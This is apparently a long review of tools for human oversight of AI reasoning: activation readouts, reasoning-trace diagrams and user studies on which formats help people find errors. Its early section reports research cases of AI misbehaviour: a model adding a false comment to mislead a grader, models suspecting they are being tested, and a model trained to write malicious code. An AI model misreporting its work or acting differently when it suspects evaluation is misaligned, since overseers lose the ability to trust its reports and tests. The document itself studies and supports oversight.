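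A list of words leaves out how the words are related. "Fake" might refer to the user's story, a search result or the model's own answer. The basic lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. More seriously, a model can use information that the lens doesn't show. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to predict the next word of a passage set in the past, its prediction fit the tense, but "past" never appeared in the readout. It appeared only when they asked when the events took place. A supervisor therefore can't assume that a model didn't use a concept just because the word is missing from the readout.

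### Cases where the readings went beyond the text

While testing Claude Mythos Preview before release, Anthropic found a transcript in which the model used a macro, a kind of programming shortcut, despite instructions not to. It then added a line to its code stating that it had not used one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLA descriptions presented the false line as a way to mislead a presumed grader. The model's written output contained none of this reasoning. A careful reader of the code could have caught the macro, but the descriptions also suggested a motive for the false line.

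Researchers can also use these displays to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested. If it does, its good behaviour in the test may not carry over to real use. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer and declined. Its reasoning in that transcript didn't mention a test, but an NLA description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

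The researchers then sampled 50 tokens from each transcript in 16 sets of tests and counted the transcripts in which any description showed such a suspicion. The share exceeded 5% in ten of the sets. In seven of those ten, no transcript stated the suspicion. The same method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both about designing tests.

Nobody can directly observe what the model suspected, so the researchers checked whether the readings moved in the expected direction. The readings generally fell when the prompts were more realistic, rose when the researchers strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested, and fell when they weakened it. This is fairly good evidence that the readings follow something real, but they are not a reliable count. Across the whole blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than a simple reading of the text did, apparently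 because the 50 sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage.

During some safety tests, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing the corresponding patterns from the model's activity could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed words including "secretly" and "trick".

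In one case, the researchers could confirm the cause. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The language appeared in NLA descriptions long before the reply began, as if the model had classified the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

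### Do the readings improve predictions?

Success stories don't show how often a tool misleads people, or whether they could have reached the same conclusion without it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this by checking whether internal readings help predict a model's behaviour. An explanation that identifies the real cause of an answer should help someone predict what happens when that cause changes.

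An AI system searched the responses of several models for odd behaviour and then ran experiments to explain it. For example, when the open model Gemma 3 27B described a short program that picks random numbers, it gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. After the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, which suggests that the original names caused it.

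The researchers turned each experiment into a yes-or-no prediction question about whether the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted the answer as yes if the measured change was at least 50 points and as no if it was at most 15, and left out experiments that fell in between. The "no" cases were hard to predict because they came from explanations that the investigating system had considered worth testing.

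The predictors were AI agents. Each saw the transcript and the proposed edit and gave a probability that the answer was yes. Some could also make up to five queries to one of three tools: an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a model that answers questions about activations. The score below is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen "yes" case than to a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The results are for 1,294 questions about Gemma:

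| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two clearly worsened Gemini's. Allowing more queries didn't help, nor did a night of automated attempts to improve the instructions. The result was the same for a smaller model and for one that reasons in writing before it answers. All four researchers had helped develop at least one of the tools, so they had little reason to want this outcome.

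The tools changed the predictors' answers, but the improvements and errors roughly cancelled out. In one error, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default settings of an unrelated tool in the prompt. When the predictor saw only the transcript, it leaned towards the right answer because it identified where the name came from. When it also saw the NLA descriptions, which referred to famous streamers at the point of the lookup, it concluded that Gemma had chosen xqc as a well-known example.

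This example also shows why the readings helped so little. They usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Among 479 cases where the edit changed the behaviour, NLA descriptions explicitly stated the cause in three. Vaguer clues appeared in 47% of the 479 cases and in 30% of the cases where the edit had little effect, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could already work out from the transcript.

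Karvonen and colleagues also questioned whether NLAs had been necessary in the published success stories. They described four behaviours, including the switch to Russian, to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes of each. The cause the NLA researchers had reported was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. An NLA might still help an investigator choose between plausible guesses, but the prediction experiment tested a similar use and found no benefit.

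The results do not rule out every use of internal readings, because the experiment did not include attribution graphs or the Jacobian lens. Attribution graphs are the more interesting omission, because they represent the causal links that the NLA descriptions lacked. The predictors also could not intervene in the model, although the Dallas example was convincing because of its interventions. Intervening would have come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict.

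How much NLAs help also depends on the behaviour being investigated. In one auditing exercise, they helped AI agents investigate a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. The agents could identify the underlying cause without seeing the training data. A hidden objective can stand out in the readings because it shows up as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. In Karvonen and colleagues' questions, the cause was usually in the prompt already, where a predictor could read it. A suspicion of being tested is more like a hidden objective in this respect, so NLAs may be more useful for detecting it than the prediction scores suggest.

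Unlike a person, an agent can read thousands of words of noisy descriptions without getting tired. But a developer who knows a model well might recognise patterns the agents missed. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether such readings would help a human supervisor.

Conklin and North (2026), in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, propose adding internal readings to a workspace for human users, and plan to compare them with the transcript alone. They want each type of reading to have its own label, because a list of words from the Jacobian lens and a paragraph from an NLA measure different things. Their planned tests include shuffled readings, which would look real but come from other parts of the conversation. If people trusted an answer just as much with shuffled readings beside it, the display would be persuading them without helping them judge the answer.

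## Turning reasoning text into diagrams

Most displays for ordinary users start from reasoning text, because using it requires no access to a model's internal activity. But people find this text hard to read.

### Why raw traces need reworking

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared how well reasoning traces train models with how easily people can follow them. They trained four small open models to answer questions about events that overlap in time, using four kinds of text in turn: raw traces from DeepSeek R1, short summaries of those traces, explanations that another model wrote afterwards, and traces that an algorithm assembled from the relevant facts. The raw traces gave the most accurate results for three of the four models. The researchers then recruited 25 people for each kind of text to rate five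 examples.

| | Raw R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Algorithm's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step (out of 5) | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps (out of 5) | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

People found the algorithm's traces easiest to follow, but those traces were among the worst training material. This gives developers a reason to leave the raw text alone and produce a readable version separately. However, the ratings only measure how hard the text felt, and a summary can feel clear because it leaves out the difficult part.

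One problem with reasoning text is its length. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small reasoning model that wrote over 15,000 tokens on average for maths questions. In the paper's own example, from DeepSeek R1, the problem was a sum that a child could do in two steps, and 65% of the trace was checking and refining.

The order of the text also makes the reasoning hard to follow. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (*When the Chain Breaks*, 2026) surveyed nine experienced users before building a display called ReasonDiag. Several lost track of what a conclusion depended on when the model corrected itself or switched to another approach. The users also looked for different things, such as the initial plan, the key assumptions or signs of repetition, so a single summary would not have suited them all.

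### From text to graph

In a graph of a reasoning trace, each node is a step and each edge is a relation between two steps. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a detailed method for producing such graphs that relies mostly on language models.

The program first splits the text into steps. Most steps are whole sentences, but a sentence that serves two purposes becomes two steps. For example, "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" contains a result and a plan to check it. The language model sometimes changes the wording as it splits the text, so the program then matches each piece to the original.

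Next, the program labels each step as planning, fact, reasoning, restatement, assumption, example, reflection or conclusion. A fact comes from the model's general knowledge, while a reasoning step derives something new from earlier steps. A reflection is a comment such as "This seems off". The program labels text from the user as context.

Reflections are a useful guide to where errors might be. In maths and science traces from three reasoning models, a grading model judged 78% of steps correct when the reflection on them was positive, 66% when it was uncertain and 46% when it was negative. A reader could reasonably start with the steps that drew uncertain or negative reflections, but would miss many errors by checking only those.

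The program then takes each step in turn and asks a language model which earlier steps it depends on, and how. There are 14 possible relations:

| What the relation describes | Relations |
|---|---|
| How a step follows from earlier material | infer, execute, restate, elaborate a fact, exemplify |
| Where a plan comes from | proceed, verify, decompose, backtrack |
| How a comment judges an earlier step | positive, negative, uncertain |
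| Whether two statements agree | support, attack |

These edges matter because most mistakes in a trace don't affect the final answer. In the reasoning models' traces, 79.6% of erroneous steps had no path to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach. Another 6.0% led to a correct answer, and only 14.4% led to a wrong one. A display that marked every wrong step without showing its consequences would therefore flag many harmless errors. But these figures depend on edges that a program inferred, and a missing edge can make a harmful error look harmless.

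Whole sentences take up too much room in a diagram, so they have to be shortened. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reduces a statement to a subject, a verb and an object where possible, for example "5am–6am", "walking toward", "Statue of Liberty". The full sentence appears when the user hovers over the node.

Shortening reasoning text can remove expressions of doubt. In one ReasonDiag session, a user noticed that DeepSeek R1 had introduced some baseball statistics with phrases like "but I'm not sure" and later treated them as settled without any new evidence. A node that gave only the player and the number would have left out the initial doubt and hidden this change.

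Long traces are also hard to lay out. Traces from the reasoning model QwQ on competition maths had 456 steps on average. At the usual 1.3 to 2 arrows per step, a graph of such a trace would have roughly 600 to 900 arrows. Designers deal with this through progressive disclosure, showing a summary first and details only on request. Graphionale lets users open and close branches of an argument, and ReasonDiag can filter out steps that matter little to the rest of the reasoning or to the answer.

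Each node in the diagram needs a link to the passage it came from, so that a reader who doubts it can check. Conklin and North propose four levels of zoom: the conversation, a single exchange, a stage of the reasoning and the original text. They also want the text to remain usable if the program fails to produce a sensible graph.

The process is still expensive for checking everyday answers. Lee and colleagues spent about 2,600 dollars annotating 1,260 traces, or roughly two dollars each. They suggest training smaller, specialised models on their data to reduce the cost.

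### A worked example with a planted error

Felder and colleagues use a problem about a girl called Betty, who is saving for a wallet. Four facts matter:

- A: the wallet costs 100 dollars.
- B: Betty has half of the money she needs.
- C: her parents give her 15 dollars.
- D: her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents.

Betty will have 50 + 15 + 30 = 95 dollars, so she needs 5 more. Suppose a model leaves the parents' gift out of the sum and writes the following trace. The table applies ReasoningFlow's labels and relations to it.

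| Step | Text | Label | Relations to earlier material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Betty has half of 100, which is 50. | Reasoning | infer from A and B |
| 2 | Her grandparents give twice 15, which is 30. | Reasoning | infer from C and D |
| 3 | Now let's add up her money. | Planning | proceed from 2 |
| 4 | 50 + 30 = 80. | Reasoning | execute 3; infer from 1 and 2 |
| 5 | So she needs 100 − 80 = 20 more. | Conclusion | infer from A and 4 |
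| 6 | Let me double-check. | Planning | verify 5 |
| 7 | 80 + 20 = 100. | Reasoning | execute 6; infer from 4 and 5 |
| 8 | Yes, that seems right. | Reflection | positive about 5 |

Leaving out the double-check, the plans and the comment, and shortening the rest, gives this graph:

```
wallet: 100 ---+-------------------------------------------------+
               |                                                 |
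               +--> savings: 50 -------+                         v
half saved ----+                       +--> total: 80 --> still needed: 20

|
parents: 15 ---+                       |
               +--> grandparents: 30 --+
twice as much -+
```

The error is visible at the total, where only two arrows lead into the node even though Betty has three sources of money. The only arrow from the parents' gift goes to the grandparents' gift. In the text, the number 15 appears in step 2, so a reader skimming it could easily think the model had counted the parents' gift in the total.

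The table also shows why the double-check failed. Step 7 starts from the total in step 4, so it would have confirmed the answer whatever that total was. A display that reported only "answer verified" would have given false reassurance.

If the model had instead included all three amounts but added them up to 85, the graph could still look sound because every arrow would be in place. The reader would have to check the sum to find the mistake. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses nine types of planted error, including missing steps, wrong calculations and confused formulas. Arrows should help most when an input is missing. When a calculation is wrong, they mainly save the reader from searching for the inputs.

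Unstated assumptions are harder still. ReasoningFlow labels a step as an assumption only if the text presents it as possibly untrue. The insurance agent wrote down "social, domestic and pleasure" use as if it were settled, so the graph would contain that step, but probably without the label that would have prompted the driver to check it.

### Argument maps

ReasoningFlow starts from text that a model wrote while working out an answer. Graphionale starts from a question and an answer, and has a language model build an argument for that answer. The result is a rationale, an explanation that justifies an answer but may not reflect how the model reached it.

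The diagram maps the argument from premises through intermediate conclusions to a final one. Each node contains one claim, and the edges between them are supports or objections, which have different colours and line styles. Suppose a puzzle asks when someone could have gone to the park. The fact that this person was walking toward the Statue of Liberty from 5am to 6am is an objection to the claim that they went to the park then. That claim is in turn an objection to the final conclusion, because the two are incompatible. This is logical, but readers must follow two objections to find one reason in favour of the answer.

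To design the maps, Wang and colleagues asked ten people at their institution who used language models every day to compare written rationales with simple graphs and sketch improvements. Many nodes contained full sentences, which felt like "reading the text again", and participants had trouble telling what the lines meant. They wanted the map to follow the way they would choose an answer themselves, by ruling out bad options and then comparing the rest.

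Another complaint was the size of the graphs. One participant suggested three or four layers of three to five nodes each, or 9 to 20 nodes in total. Fitting a 456-step trace within that limit would mean hiding or dropping over 95% of its steps.

Graphionale uses short nodes, colours and collapsible branches to address these requests. In a separate experiment with 204 people, the researchers tested whether such maps improve decisions.

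Before that experiment, two people checked 180 generated maps, 30 for each of six types of puzzle. Five maps (2.8%) had structural faults. All five had too many edges, and all came from puzzles about putting seven objects in order.

For 60 of the 180 maps, the researchers had deliberately given the model a wrong answer to defend. Three patterns marked these maps:

| Fault in the argument | Maps | Share of the 60 |
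|---|---|---|
| Omitted important evidence | 10 | 17% |
| Included false or invented evidence | 26 | 43% |
| Drew a wrong conclusion from valid evidence | 30 | 50% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some maps had more than one fault. The 120 maps for correct answers had almost none of these faults, but they had milder problems, such as redundant steps (15 maps) and claims about fine visual details that nobody could verify from the picture (10 maps).

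Encouragingly, the maps showed visible signs of wrong answers, but real errors may be harder to spot. A model told to defend an answer it did not choose will probably argue badly, whereas one that has made its own mistake may produce a more convincing map. The researchers had also refined their instructions after seeing faults in earlier maps, so the low fault rate may not carry over to new kinds of question.

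### Trees, playback, code and timelines

Some tools avoid the difficulty of extracting a structure from finished text. *ReasonGraph* (Li, Shareghi and Collier, 2025) prompts the model to write its reasoning in a format that software can turn directly into a diagram. For a tree, the model proposes several options at each stage and scores each between 0 and 1, and the software highlights the path with the highest total. In an example about moving from journalism to book editing, freelance work scored 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.8, while formal training and an internship scored 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 2.2. The tree matches what the model wrote, but the scores are also just text the model generated, and writing in this format may change the reasoning.

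Zhou and colleagues tag the facts, steps, formulas, calculations and variables in an explanation, then produce several displays from the same tags. One shows the explanation a step at a time, with buttons to go forward or back. The problem stays on screen throughout, and each quantity keeps the same colour wherever it appears. Another display writes the reasoning as lines resembling computer code. Betty's mistake would read `total = savings + grandparents`, making the missing amount about as easy to see as in the graph.

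Timelines show a clear reading order but leave out most of the detail about how steps depend on each other. ReTrace groups consecutive steps into four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking it and giving the final answer. A bar along the bottom shows how many steps each phase took. Short phases can be easy to overlook when long ones take up most of the space. Another version of ReTrace gives every phase a block of the same size, which keeps short phases visible but can make a few sentences look as important as a hundred.

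Felder and colleagues also built a version with nodes and arrows, but dropped it after trying it with four experts. One liked the arrows, while the others preferred the timeline or the blocks. In dense traces, following the crossing lines had no advantage over reading left to right or top to bottom.

ReasonDiag places the steps along a timeline and draws red arcs from each suspected error to the later steps that depend on it. A more detailed view outlines a step in red if it looks correct in itself but rests on an earlier error. One mathematics student used this view on a 97-step trace of a subtraction problem. The answer was outlined in red, and the student followed the red lines back from it to a step where the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. But when a step had many links, one user found it "impossible to tell which node connects to which".

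### What a diagram can hide or get wrong

An arrow represents a relation between steps in the text, which may not be a causal link inside the model. Lee and colleagues tested whether the two match in QwQ's maths traces. They hid one step from the model and measured how much this changed the probabilities of the words in a later step. If the arrows matched causal links, hiding a step should mainly affect the steps it points to. But these measurements predicted the arrows no better than assuming that each step depends on the few steps just before it.

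The distance between steps makes such measurements noisy, so the arrows may still match the model's computation. But readers need further evidence before treating an arrow as a cause. In Betty's case, the arrow from the total to the answer would look the same if the model had reached 20 before writing any sums.

Grouping steps can also hide a contradiction. Conklin and North propose a rule for collapsing a graph into groups: keep every edge that crosses from one group to another, along with its type and the number of such edges. For groups *A* and *B* and relation *r*, that number is

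$$n_r(A,B) = \left|\{(u,v) \in E_r : \pi(u) = A,\ \pi(v) = B\}\right|, \qquad A \neq B$$

where *E<sub>r</sub>* is the set of edges with relation *r*, and π(*u*) is the group that contains step *u*. Suppose the insurance agent's trace says at step 12 that a policy includes a courtesy car and at step 40 that the car costs extra, with an "attack" edge between the two. If the steps are in different groups, the collapsed graph still shows one attack. If both are in a group called "courtesy car", the edge disappears when the group closes. Conklin and North therefore also want each group's summary to state any unresolved disagreements, a safeguard that they have not yet tested.

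The model that draws the diagram can make mistakes of its own. Researchers often measure this with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the program's edges that are right) with recall (the share of the right edges that the program found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

On traces that people had annotated by hand, the best of five language models scored 0.865 for labelling steps but only 0.646 for edges. If the people and the program each drew 100 edges, about 65 would match. People working independently agreed closely on the edges (0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the task is clear enough for people to do consistently. When a person corrected the program's finished graphs, the score for edges rose to 0.869. That is an easier test, since someone editing a plausible graph may leave doubtful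 edges in place.

Labels and summaries can mislead as well. In the original trace about Betty's wallet, DeepSeek R1 reached the right answer, then repeated the same sums and got the same result. The model that annotated the trace for ReTrace labeled this "Correction", although nothing had changed, and described the answer as "rigorously verified" in its summary. Someone who read only the top level could conclude that R1 had found and fixed a mistake.

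ReasonDiag adds automatic error detection, but most of its warnings are false alarms. On 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, it found 80% of the errors on average, and 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong. When the researchers simply asked GPT-5 whether each sentence contained an error, it found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its warnings were right.

Many of ReasonDiag's false alarms result from its design. It flags a factual claim if it finds conflicting sources or none at all, and it flags a logical step if even a minor assumption is missing. Chen and colleagues accept this because a reader can check a short list of flagged items faster than a whole trace. The argument is reasonable as long as readers do check. Readers who accept every red mark without checking will reject sound reasoning, and those who learn to ignore the marks will miss real errors.

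## Which formats help people find errors

A diagram of reasoning helps with oversight only if people who read it catch more mistakes than people who read the same reasoning as text. Many evaluations don't test this. Felder and colleagues had 18 people read long reasoning traces as raw text and in the two visual versions of ReTrace. The visual versions helped people summarise the model's strategy and took less effort, but a person can summarise a flawed strategy accurately without noticing the flaw. Chen and colleagues evaluated ReasonDiag through two case studies and interviews with 16 people. These show how people use the tool, but not how many errors they would have found without it.

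Four experiments come closer to an answer. In each, researchers presented roughly the same reasoning in different formats and counted people's right and wrong judgements. The results conflict, partly because the tasks and errors differed.

### Stepwise text, code and graphs

Zhou and colleagues recruited 129 undergraduates at two US universities and analysed the results of 125. Each student checked ten solutions to grade-school maths problems in one of four formats: plain text, stepwise text with playback buttons, lines resembling code, or a graph. The solutions had four to seven steps. Students had unlimited time to judge whether each solution was correct and, if they thought it wasn't, to name the faulty step.

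| | Plain text | Stepwise text | Code-like steps | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Faulty step identified | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Average time per solution | 64.7 s | 59.5 s | 60.1 s | 57.9 s |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text on the first two measures. They didn't differ significantly from one another in correct judgements, and none of the pairwise differences in time was significant.

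The first row gives accuracy over all ten solutions, nine of which were wrong, although the abstract presents it as error detection. A student who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, more than any of the four groups. A format that merely made people suspicious would therefore have scored well. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the false-alarm rate for each format is based on about 31 judgements. Zhou and colleagues say that a balanced set would have needed 18 solutions per student, which they considered too tiring.

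The second row is more convincing, because people can't identify the wrong step from general suspicion alone. Someone who picked a step at random would be right only 14% to 25% of the time. The graph's advantage over plain text is also larger here, at 19 percentage points.

It is less clear that the graph itself caused the improvement. All three interactive formats also kept the problem beside the solution, summarised its key quantities and gave each quantity its own colour. The plain text had none of these aids. Since results were similar across the three interactive formats, the shared aids may account for much of the improvement. A fifth group with plain text and the same side panel would have helped separate the two explanations.

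Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between formats for any single type of error, so the experiment can't confirm that arrows help most when an input is missing. The paper also gives the same overall test statistic (H = 13.12) for correct judgements, faulty steps and response times. This is probably a reporting mistake, because three different sets of data are very unlikely to produce the same value. The pairwise comparisons differ and are safer to rely on.

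### The same graph for verbal and visual puzzles

Wang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison between text and graphs. They generated both versions of each rationale from the same argument map, and gave the text headings and bullet points so that it wasn't at an unfair disadvantage. Of their 204 online participants, 107 solved verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects from a list of clues. The other 97 solved visual puzzles, in which they had to find the pattern in a grid of shapes and choose the missing piece.

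Each person saw either text or graphs throughout and worked on 15 puzzles, ten of them hard. They answered each puzzle alone, read the AI rationale and then gave a final answer. Five of the 15 rationales defended a wrong answer. The table shows how results with graphs differed from those with text, in percentage points. The figures marked "about" follow from the paper's coefficients and were not statistically significant.

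| Graph compared with text | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | −14.4 | about +11 |
| Wrong AI answers replaced with the right one | +12.7 | −23.3 |
| Under-reliance | about +3 | +18.6 |
| Appropriate reliance | about +3 | −16.5 |

With the graphs, people accepted fewer wrong answers on verbal puzzles. Most of the benefit came on hard puzzles, where over-reliance fell by 19.9 points and the share of the AI's errors that people corrected rose by 18.2 points. The graphs had no reliable benefit on easy puzzles, but each participant saw only one easy puzzle with a wrong rationale, so this was a weak test. Appropriate reliance barely changed overall, because two-thirds of the rationales were right and people rejected slightly more of those.

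The graphs did harm on visual puzzles at both levels of difficulty. Wang and colleagues argue that a diagram helps when its structure matches the problem's. Each node in the graph of a verbal puzzle can hold an inference that the reader can check against the clues. For a visual puzzle, a node might describe the number or shading of the shapes in a row, so the reader has to find those shapes in the picture while also following the argument.

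People also spent less time on the visual puzzles with graphs (28.2 seconds) than with text (36.7 seconds). The researchers suggest that the graph gave people a feeling of understanding that replaced checking. That could explain the speed, but it doesn't fit the rise in under-reliance. People who wrongly feel they have followed an argument should be more inclined to accept its conclusion, yet they rejected many more right answers. They may instead have given up connecting the graph to the picture and kept their own first answer.

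### Highlights that make wrong answers more convincing

Colour can link a solution to the problem without changing the layout. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models repeat each question with its key facts marked, then mark the matching phrases in the answer. A reader can then see which fact each statement uses.

The researchers collected 120 of these answers to arithmetic and reading questions, half of them wrong because of the models' own mistakes, and made a plain version of each by removing the marks. Each of 63 students judged ten answers, either all highlighted or all plain, with at most two minutes per answer and no scratch paper.

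| | Highlighted | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| Average time per answer | 47 s | 62 s |

People accepted 45% of the wrong answers with highlights and 28% without. They became more willing to accept answers in general, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Sensitivity (d′), which corrects for that general willingness, works out to about 1.1 with highlights and 1.4 without.

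One wrong answer that people accepted shows how this can happen. In a passage about an American football game, a kicker made field goals of 46 and 19 yards in the fourth quarter, then ended the game with one of 37 yards. The model didn't count the last field goal and answered "two" instead of "three". It hadn't highlighted that field goal either, so a reader who checked the highlighted phrases would have found that they all supported the answer.

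The scoring rule may exaggerate these differences. When a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded the judgement as "incorrect". Students with plain text were slower and so probably ran out of time more often. A timeout would have counted as a caught error if the answer was wrong and as a false alarm if it was right. Both effects go in the same direction as the reported results.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that language models are usually right, so the gain on right answers can outweigh the loss on wrong ones. If *q* is the share of answers that are right, the expected accuracy of people's judgements is

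$$P = q\,h_{\text{right}} + (1-q)\,h_{\text{wrong}}$$

where the two *h* values are people's accuracy on right and wrong answers. With the figures above, highlights come out ahead once the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Across 17 sets of questions, the researchers estimate an average gain of just over three points.

This calculation is correct but has little to do with oversight. Take 100 answers, 90 of them right:

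| Out of 100 answers | Highlighted | Plain | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected | 14.0 | 19.1 | 0 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 4.5 | 2.8 | 10 |
| Accuracy of judgements | 81.5% | 78.2% | 90% |

By this standard, it is best not to check at all. If one kind of error does more harm than the other, highlights are worth having here only when accepting a wrong answer is less than about three times as harmful as rejecting a right one. They would not be worth having for the driver choosing between an hour's inconvenience and an uninsured crash. The calculation also assumes that people check as carefully when one answer in ten is wrong as they did when half were wrong.

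It may be possible to point people to evidence without making them less critical. In *HANSEL* (2026), people checked a web agent's answers using interactive evidence. The share of correct final answers rose from 89.3% to 96.4% when the agent was right and from 60.7% to 67.9% when it was wrong. The overall difference wasn't statistically significant, so this result is only suggestive.

### Plans, decompositions and plain chains

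Developers can also change the form of reasoning by asking the model to write it differently. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats that GPT-5 produced from different instructions:

- a direct answer
- a plain chain of thought
- five chains with a majority vote
- a plan followed by its execution
- a decomposition into smaller questions
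- a general template filled in for the problem

The 50 participants, recruited through classes at one university, worked on arithmetic, logic or factual questions that required combining several pieces of information. To test how well people found errors, the researchers gave each person one problem in all six formats, in random order, and planted a single error in some versions. The table gives results for four formats, as counts because the numbers are small.

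| Format | Errors noticed | Faulty step found | False alarms | Chosen as most helpful overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain | 22 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Decomposition | 24 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
| Plan | 23 of 24 | 12 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
| Template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 7 |

People noticed nearly all the errors in every format, but how often they could locate them varied by format. When there was an error, they found the faulty step in 88% of plain chains, 73% of decompositions and 50% of plans. Lim and colleagues report higher figures, such as 95.5% for the plain chain, because they leave out people who did not pick a step.

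These comparisons come without significance tests. The gap between the plain chain and the plan, nine people out of 24, is hard to attribute to chance. The gap in false alarms is only three people out of 26 and could easily be due to chance, so a larger study is needed to establish whether plans and decompositions make people see errors that aren't there.

A plan may make an error harder to locate because the same idea can appear twice. If the plan says to add the wrong two numbers and a later step adds them, a reader could reasonably mark either as the error, but the researchers accepted only the step where they had planted it.

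The comparison has other weaknesses. The formats differ in wording and length as well as structure, because the model wrote each one from scratch. Errors in the factual questions appeared only in decompositions and templates, so the formats didn't face the same mix of tasks. Someone who has worked out the answer from the first version can also use it to check the other five. Random order spreads this advantage evenly across the formats, but the advantage probably helps explain why people noticed almost every error.

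The results of Zhou and colleagues and of Lim and colleagues are compatible if breaking text into steps helps and adding a plan on top does not. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the plain text that did worst was written in paragraphs. Lim and colleagues displayed their chains, including the successful plain chain, as short numbered steps beside the problem, which is closer to Zhou and colleagues' stepwise text. Lim and colleagues did not test graphs.

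### Preferred formats and effective formats

Wang and colleagues found the clearest mismatch between preference and performance. On verbal puzzles, graphs reduced over-reliance, but people rated them lower than text for satisfaction, usability and learning. On visual puzzles, graphs made decisions worse, but people rated them as more satisfying, engaging and helpful. People found the task more demanding with graphs on both kinds of puzzle.

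Catching an error can make a display less pleasant to use. Among people who solved verbal puzzles with graphs, 23% tied their confidence in the design to whether the AI's reasoning was right, compared with 6% for visual puzzles. One participant said that after a single mistake, "I didn't trust the AI to give me a correct answer". Making such mistakes less obvious could raise satisfaction scores, but it would make the display worse for oversight.

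Each of these participants saw only one format, so the results compare ratings between groups. Participants in Lim and colleagues' study could compare formats directly, and their preferences were less clear than the paper's summary suggests. The plan received 13 votes as the most helpful format, and the plain chain received 11. Across eight more specific questions, participants chose the plain chain most often (91 of 400 votes, compared with 87 for the plan and 83 for the decomposition).

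More worryingly, the plan got the most votes for judging whether reasoning was reliable and for feeling confident about whether to trust it, although people located only half the errors in it. The decomposition got the most votes for showing where reasoning went wrong, which was roughly right, since it came second in the test.

People can also prefer the format they perform better with. Students who used Zhou and colleagues' graphs found more faulty steps and gave the highest ratings for satisfaction and for help with identifying errors. Neither high nor low ratings reliably show whether a format helps people find errors, so a designer shouldn't assume that an unpopular format must help.

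### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the different kinds of errors the studies used. Nguyen and colleagues used mistakes that models had made unprompted, while Zhou and colleagues and Lim and colleagues used solutions with planted errors. Wang and colleagues had a model defend answers they knew were wrong.

A display can repeat a natural error. If a model leaves out a fact, its highlights are likely to leave it out too. Zhou and colleagues also used matching colours, but their display put a summary of the problem's key quantities beside the solution. If that summary was accurate even when a step was wrong, it gave students something independent to check the step against, much like an ecological display that takes its data directly from the fuel gauge. A summary based on the model's own misreading of the problem might have helped far less.

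The mix of right and wrong answers also affects which formats appear to work. Wrong answers made up 90% of the set in Zhou and colleagues' study, 50% in Nguyen and colleagues' and 33% in Wang and colleagues'. When most answers are wrong, formats that encourage suspicion score better than formats that encourage acceptance. Zhou and colleagues' interactive formats therefore probably didn't succeed by making people more compliant, since accepting more answers would have lowered their scores. But participants who keep finding errors will also keep looking for them, which users of a reliable product may not do.

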